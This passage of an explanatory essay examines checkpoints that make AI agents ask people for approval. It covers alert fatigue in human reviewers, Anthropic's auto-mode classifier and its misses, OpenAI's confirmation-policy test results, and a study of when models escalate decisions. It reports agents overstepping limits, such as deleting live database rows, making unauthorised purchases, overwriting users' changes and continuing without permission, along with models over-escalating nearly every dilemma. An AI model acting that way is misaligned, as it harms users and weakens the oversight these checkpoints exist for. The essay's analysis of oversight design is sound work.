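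The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks very much like alert fatigue. Unless the researchers chose the position of the dangerous command at random, the drop could partly reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. The low-prevalence effect may also have contributed, since dangerous commands were extremely rare.

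Anthropic's data from real use point the same way. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

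In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and auto mode let about nine of them (17%) through. These cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so people had already caught at least some of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The manager's vague instruction about customers who have left could easily cause the same mistake.

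Anthropic nevertheless began making auto mode the default for several of its subscription plans in August. Like the ethical governor, auto mode can veto an action without involving a person. When it blocks an action, Claude usually tries a safer approach. Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

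A person who sees a prompt only after repeated blocks has more reason to read it than one who sees fifty routine prompts. This may be the design's most promising feature, but Anthropic has reported results only for the software's decisions, not for how carefully people review these rarer requests.

### Asking before spending money

OpenAI's agents combine the two designs. People write a confirmation policy that sets out when the model must pause for approval, for instance before making a purchase or sending certain messages. The model has to detect when the policy applies. Developers can change the policy, so the shop could add a rule about unpaid refunds.

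OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how well three models confirmed their actions with users in the company's tests. The largest, Sol, scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for general cases. The two smaller models scored about the same. If these scores are the share of cases handled correctly, Sol got about 7 in 100 general cases wrong. The shop's refund rule would probably count as a general case, because it depends on noticing a fact about the customer, which is harder than recognising a payment.

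OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures what the policy achieves. OpenAI gave four models office tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, and counted "misaligned outcomes" such as leaks of private data or purchases that nobody had authorised. Each task had a safe way to finish it. The rates were as follows:

| Model | Any misaligned outcome, without policy | Any misaligned outcome, with policy | Unauthorised transactions, without policy | Unauthorised transactions, with policy |
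|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

A policy telling the agent when to ask for approval cut bad outcomes by more than half for the three GPT-5.6 models. Sol's rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero. Astra caused far fewer bad outcomes to begin with, and the policy made little difference to its overall rate. Its rate of data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, but such a small change could easily be chance.

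OpenAI also reported these results itself and deliberately made the tests difficult, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. They are good evidence that a written policy can make an agent stop, but they don't measure how well users review what they are asked to approve. If a user carelessly approved a fraudulent purchase, the purchase would presumably count as authorised. The results also omit the number of unnecessary confirmations, so a shop can't use them to estimate how many prompts its manager would have to answer.

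An agent can also destroy data by overwriting it, and a prompt that appears only before a "delete" command would not prevent this. In another of OpenAI's tests, the agent had to complete a task without overwriting the user's changes to the same material. Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding this, slightly below the 0.88 of the earlier GPT-5.5.

### When the model has to decide

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well language models choose when to act and when to escalate to a person. They used eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The models had to predict decisions that people had made: whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated more highly. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate it.

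In the main runs, the model also received a signal, a sentence about how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. For example, it might read that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers used this signal to vary the apparent chance of error and see whether escalation changed with it.

All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but they differed widely in how much accuracy they required before acting. The estimated accuracy at which a model would escalate half of its cases was 53% for GPT-5-mini, so it was willing to act when it was barely better than chance. The figure was 92% for Llama 4 Maverick and above 100% for two other models, which means that on the fitted trend those two would escalate most cases even if they could not be wrong. When a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the right figure is 75%. Larger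 models were not consistently closer to it than smaller ones.

The models did worse at judging their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju stopped telling the models how accurate they were, then calculated what stated accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. In 201 of 304 comparisons (66%), this figure was higher than the model's real accuracy, so the model was overconfident. The measure is indirect because the researchers didn't ask the models to estimate their accuracy, and a model may respond differently to a stated percentage than to its own uncertainty.

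Averages can also hide large errors in a model's estimates of its own accuracy. GPT-5-mini appeared to estimate its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%, but the estimate was 38 points too low in some loan cases and 27 points too high in some cases about toxic comments. A company that checked only the average would conclude that the model's estimates were reliable, then find that it asked for human review far too often on loans and far too rarely on toxic comments.

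Instructions helped some models decide when to escalate. The researchers told GPT-5-mini that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, and its share of correct choices between acting and asking rose from 65% to 76%, then to 87% with more reasoning as well. A small Qwen model barely improved with the penalty instruction alone, but went from 62% to 79% when it could also reason at length.

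Training worked best. The researchers taught the Qwen model to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. The trained model made almost no mistakes, even on films, which it had not seen in training. Without the signal, it made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and correctly applied the rule to that number. With a cost ratio of four, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned to apply the rule, but not to recognise when it was likely to be wrong. This limits how much such training would help the manager's agent, which will seldom be told how accurate it is when deciding whether to delete his customers' records.

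A prediction also counted as correct if it matched what people had done, whether or not that was fair. If lenders had unjustly turned down a group of applicants, a model that confidently did the same would have been correct by this measure and would have had no reason to escalate. Better calibration would make such a model less likely to flag the injustice.

### Escalating nearly everything

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also gave six of the models moral dilemmas about a self-driving car that is about to crash. In one, the car can kill two elderly pedestrians or swerve and kill three passengers. The models predicted which group people would choose to save, then decided whether to escalate.

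The six models escalated between 68% and 100% of the cases. The signal about what people usually choose barely changed the average rate, which was about 90% with it and 92% without it. Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell from 95% to 84% with the signal, while the other five models' rates changed by three points or less.

The researchers consider this appropriate because such dilemmas have no objectively correct answer, which is a fair defence of any single escalation. The cost rule also supports escalating. With the signal, the models' predictions were right only 61% to 70% of the time, below the 75% they would need if a mistake were four times as bad as asking. A signal about what most people would choose also arguably shouldn't determine who ought to live.

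But a checkpoint has to select cases, and these models escalated nearly all of them. Suppose the benefits agency's software finds 1,000 stop orders a week that raise some moral question, and a model escalates 900. At ten minutes each, that is 150 hours of work, enough for four full-time reviewers. A single reviewer would have only two and a half minutes per file. She would give the Belfast family's case no more time than several hundred that need much less, and she would probably develop alert fatigue.

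More information alone won't fix the agency's problem if it has as little effect on the model as the signal did. The agency could use a fixed moral threshold to select the most harmful orders and let the model add a limited number of others each day. The model would then have to rank the orders it would flag instead of flagging them all. This experiment did not test that ranking.

The car dilemmas are also unusually easy to recognize as moral problems because they involve choosing which group of people dies, whereas an instruction to delete former customers' records looks like routine maintenance. A model that escalates every crash might still overlook the woman waiting for her refund. The experiment can't show whether this happens. Its OpenAI models did not take part in the crash test, and they are older than those in the two system cards.

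Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 after tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope and sometimes continued a task without asking permission. A checkpoint that relies on the model to ask may therefore not run. The shop would be safer with a database that blocks permanent deletions until the manager enters a code, and that keeps a backup for a month in case he enters it without reading the prompt.
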